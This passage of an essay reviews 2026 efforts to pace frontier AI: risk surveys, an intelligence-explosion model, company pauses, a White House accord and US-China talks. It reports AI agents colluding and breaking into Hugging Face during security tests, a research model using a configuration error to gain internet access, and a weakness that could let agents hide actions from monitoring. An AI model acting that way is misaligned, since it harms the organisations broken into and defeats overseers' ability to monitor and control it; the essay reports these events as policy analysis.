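| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |

"Competitive dynamics" means that developers or states race each other and so release unsafe systems. "Power centralisation" means that AI concentrates power and wealth among those who control the strongest systems. The experts thought that sensible measures could remove more than half of the danger from racing but only about two-fifths of that from concentrated power. The estimated risk from power centralisation fell less even though it started slightly higher and, as Saeri's team notes, higher risks have more room to fall. One expert thought power centralisation would persist because the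 companies that develop AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits.

These figures include catastrophes that humanity would easily survive, such as a cyberattack that cost $100 billion, so they are not estimates of existential risk. Forecasting tournaments with a much higher threshold, 800 million deaths in one case, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030. The panel was probably also more worried than AI experts in general, since some members had volunteered and each rated only risks in their own field. Saeri and colleagues did not specify the "pragmatic" measures, so one expert may have pictured audits and another a limit on speed. The survey is good evidence that many specialists consider the race dangerous and partly manageable, but it can't show how much a slowdown would help.

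### Research that speeds itself up

The strongest argument for preparing to slow down came in September 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) considers what would happen if AI systems did most of the work of building their successors. Each better model would add to the workforce that builds the next, and years of progress might take only months. Its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered the methods behind modern AI.

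In their model, the outcome depends on two quantities. One, λ, measures how much extra research labour adds to progress. The other, β, measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ is greater than β, each doubling in the quality of AI software takes less time than the one before. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The time until progress is ten times as fast as today is then roughly

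T = 4.5 × 0.9 / (1 − 2^−(λ−β)) months

Averages from earlier research put λ − β at 0.39, which makes T about 17 months. After that, progress that takes a year today would take five weeks. But the result is very sensitive to this difference. If λ − β were 0.1, the same speed-up would take about five years, and if it were zero or negative, there would be no speed-up.

The evidence can't rule out the slower cases. In two of the three areas of AI covered by the earlier research, the range of plausible values includes some at which progress would fade. The calculation also leaves out shortages of computing power. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion. Chan and colleagues discuss these problems and don't estimate the probability of an explosion. They add that AI might surpass people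 in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it does in general, which would give society more time to respond.

They expect an explosion to raise the risk of conflict, because a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack, or threaten to, before it could. Their claim about preventive attack adds little evidence because they cite Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang for it. Their claim that a leader with advanced AI would need fewer supporters draws on the Forethought report on coups, which shares an author, Tom Davidson, with their own work. But they accept that AI could make states more secure in areas where it helps defenders more than attackers.

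Chan and colleagues want governments to develop ways of pacing automated research, such as a limit on how much a company's AI may improve in a given period, or the ability to pause particular work in a data centre. They do not call for an immediate halt. Companies and countries would also need a way to check that others were keeping to an agreement. They argue that all this must exist in advance because an intelligence explosion would happen too fast for normal policymaking. They also warn that a government could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except one it favoured.

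### From February to August

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new safety policy that dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the race models, which predict the most pressure to cut corners when the race is close, but it also makes Anthropic's commitment weakest at that point.

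In the spring the federal government also considered a delay. President Trump called off the 21 May signing of an order on advanced AI because he disliked the text, then signed a revised version on 2 June. It asks companies to give the government access to advanced models a month before release, whereas an earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Participation is voluntary. Even the 90-day version would have delayed only a model's release. The company could still have used the model in its own research, where Chan and colleagues think an explosion would start.

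In July, staff in the AI industry issued a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. That month, OpenAI agents that were supposed to take security tests separately instead worked together and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks and delaying its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks.

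### September's essay, pause and accord

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed first placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the industry's pace, and finally cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would too, but neither promise limited the speed of development.

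On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company halted training of its most capable models, had teams of AI agents look for other ways out, and fixed the weaknesses they found. It resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

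OpenAI did not disclose the restart until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had published further weaknesses from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

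Meanwhile, Trump had met China's president, Xi Jinping, at the White House. They agreed to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). But Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

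On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the four layers of checks that they promised:

1. Controls that monitor models during training and use, so that they don't, for example, break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks these controls and fixes problems.
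3. An outside auditor that tests whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that reviews the audits and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). It has no formal means of enforcement, although Trump called it "morally binding". It could still slow a company if an auditor found a serious fault and the board insisted on fixing it before training continued.

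### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic acted on its promise first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, six METR staff have desks at the company and roughly the same access to its tools as its own risk assessors. They can't see customer data or legally protected exchanges, and they need special permission to see the design of models. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, though the company may redact passages in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far.

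Anthropic compares this to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its behaviour, but METR can only publish what it finds. If METR concluded that Anthropic was moving too fast, the company could disagree and continue.

OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. It presented the agreements as a way of meeting the White House accord and did not mention the stronger promise Altman had made on 12 September. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise because they don't give the assessors employee-level access (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). He hopes that this first phase will lead to fuller access.

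The other parts of the accord were moving slowly, and more than two months after the signing the companies were still setting dates for its main provisions. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that administration officials met the six companies on 3 December to discuss how to carry it out. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. A federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or around the start of February.

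### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the purpose of the dialogue with China on 10 November. The two countries would share ways of testing advanced models before release and alert each other directly to serious incidents, while continuing to compete, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into Chinese systems, for example, a prompt alert explaining what happened might stop Beijing from mistaking the incident for an attack.

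Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. A shared rule on military AI would be a real achievement, but it would need a definition of "major" and a way to check compliance, and Bessent's remarks included neither.

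They spent only about an hour together and also had to cover trade, farm exports and Iran. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that disputes over advanced chips remained unresolved. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that day that the two governments still had to settle the details of the incident channel. Neither the channel nor the dialogue, as Bessent described it, would limit how fast either country develops AI.

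### Few developers, private decisions

The concentration of AI development in a few leading companies made some of this easier. Altman could answer Amodei's proposal on the day it appeared, and the heads of the main American companies could all meet together. Hundreds of equally capable companies could hardly have agreed on shared checks within weeks. But no Chinese developer signed the accord, and Baker Botts points out that its controls don't appear to apply to the wider AI industry.

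The pauses are evidence against the bleakest race models, in which no firm would stop while its rivals carried on. OpenAI stopped more than once, though no law or treaty required it to. However, it had strong self-interested reasons to stop. It was informing more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating leading AI companies. A company that can't contain its own agents might stop purely to protect itself.

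Stopping also cost little. At the recent rate of about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, 11 days of progress is worth

14 × 11/365 ≈ 0.4 points

The best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about two points apart in September, so OpenAI could pause for this long without much risk of falling behind. It could also find and repair the faults in days. A model with dangerous goals that nobody knew how to fix would require a much longer pause, and nothing in 2026 shows that a company would accept one.

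Secrecy limited the pauses' effect on other companies. Because OpenAI disclosed its restart three weeks late, a rival willing to pause for as long as OpenAI did would not have known when to resume. Firms would struggle to keep an agreement to pause if each learned only weeks later what the others had done. Evaluators embedded in a company could solve this by confirming that its pause was still in force, without revealing anything else about its research.

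OpenAI also decided for itself when its repairs were good enough. A temporary pause is sensible in principle, since a company should be able to restart once it has fixed the problem, but the company that decides whether the problem is fixed also has the most to gain from restarting. A company can also revise a general promise before the situation it was meant for arises, as Anthropic did when it changed its policy in February.

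The law might give voluntary promises a little force. The FTC is looking into possible unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that falsely claimed to have met the accord might face such a charge. The threat of a charge would deter lies about compliance, but it wouldn't stop a company from openly withdrawing its promise.

The experts in the Delphi study thought that the developers of general-purpose AI, and the governments and regulators that oversee them, are mainly responsible for reducing these risks. Saeri and colleagues worry that companies' safeguards and government oversight could weaken together, because competition puts a careful company at a disadvantage and gives it a reason to lobby for weaker rules. Events in 2026 partly support this concern. Anthropic dropped its promise because of competitors, and Trump resisted new rules because of China. But the developers accepted more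 outside scrutiny than they had a year earlier, and some of their leaders asked for regulation.

These attempts do not appear to have slowed AI development overall. METR found that in October, a month after Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace, the company he runs, Anthropic, was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Progress might have been faster still without the pauses, and the attempts had had only a few months to take effect.

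### The case against slowing

Trump's main argument is that the United States leads in AI and should keep its lead. When he called off the signing in May, he told reporters that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Fortune (2026). David Sacks, an investor who has advised him on AI, called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America". In remarks reported by CGTN (2026), he added that winning the race meant removing hurdles created by state legislatures and Washington politicians.

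In Shenzhen, Trump described AI as almost entirely positive, with some negative aspects that people need to handle with great care. He objected to what he called "globalist" regulation, which he thought would stifle the technology. He and Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, prefer to enforce existing laws strictly against companies that behave badly. This approach works best for limited harms with an obvious culprit, and offers much less protection against a loss of control that leaves nobody able to sue.

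Ferguson has also warned that large companies could use talk of safety to obtain rules that keep smaller competitors out. His suspicion is reasonable, because the companies that signed the accord can afford auditors and a start-up may not be able to. Badly designed rules could leave even fewer companies in control of AI. Chan and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by reserving the strictest reporting and auditing for companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research or above a capability threshold.

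Delaying AI also harms people who would benefit from it. Faster progress might bring medical cures years or decades earlier, and some patients would die waiting for them if AI were delayed. Slower progress would also leave the world exposed to existing dangers for longer. These harms matter more the longer the delay lasts. Eleven days, or even a few months, is a small sacrifice if it prevents a disaster, but a halt of several decades could lead to millions of deaths.

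The argument about China is the hardest to answer because American models had only a four-month lead over China's Kimi K3. A 90-day delay in American development would use up three-quarters of that lead, but a 90-day review before release would cause a much shorter delay, since companies could keep developing their next models during it. A long halt by American companies alone could let Chinese developers catch up, unless a shortage of chips held them back.

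Xi's call for coordination suggests the United States might not have to slow down alone. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) presents Xi's and Trump's speeches as a contrast between caution and freedom to innovate. Yet the country behind has the most to gain if the country ahead slows down, so Xi's words alone are weak evidence that China would accept a limit on its own development. An offer to let outsiders check Chinese data centres would be much stronger evidence, and the United States would have to be willing to open its own in return.
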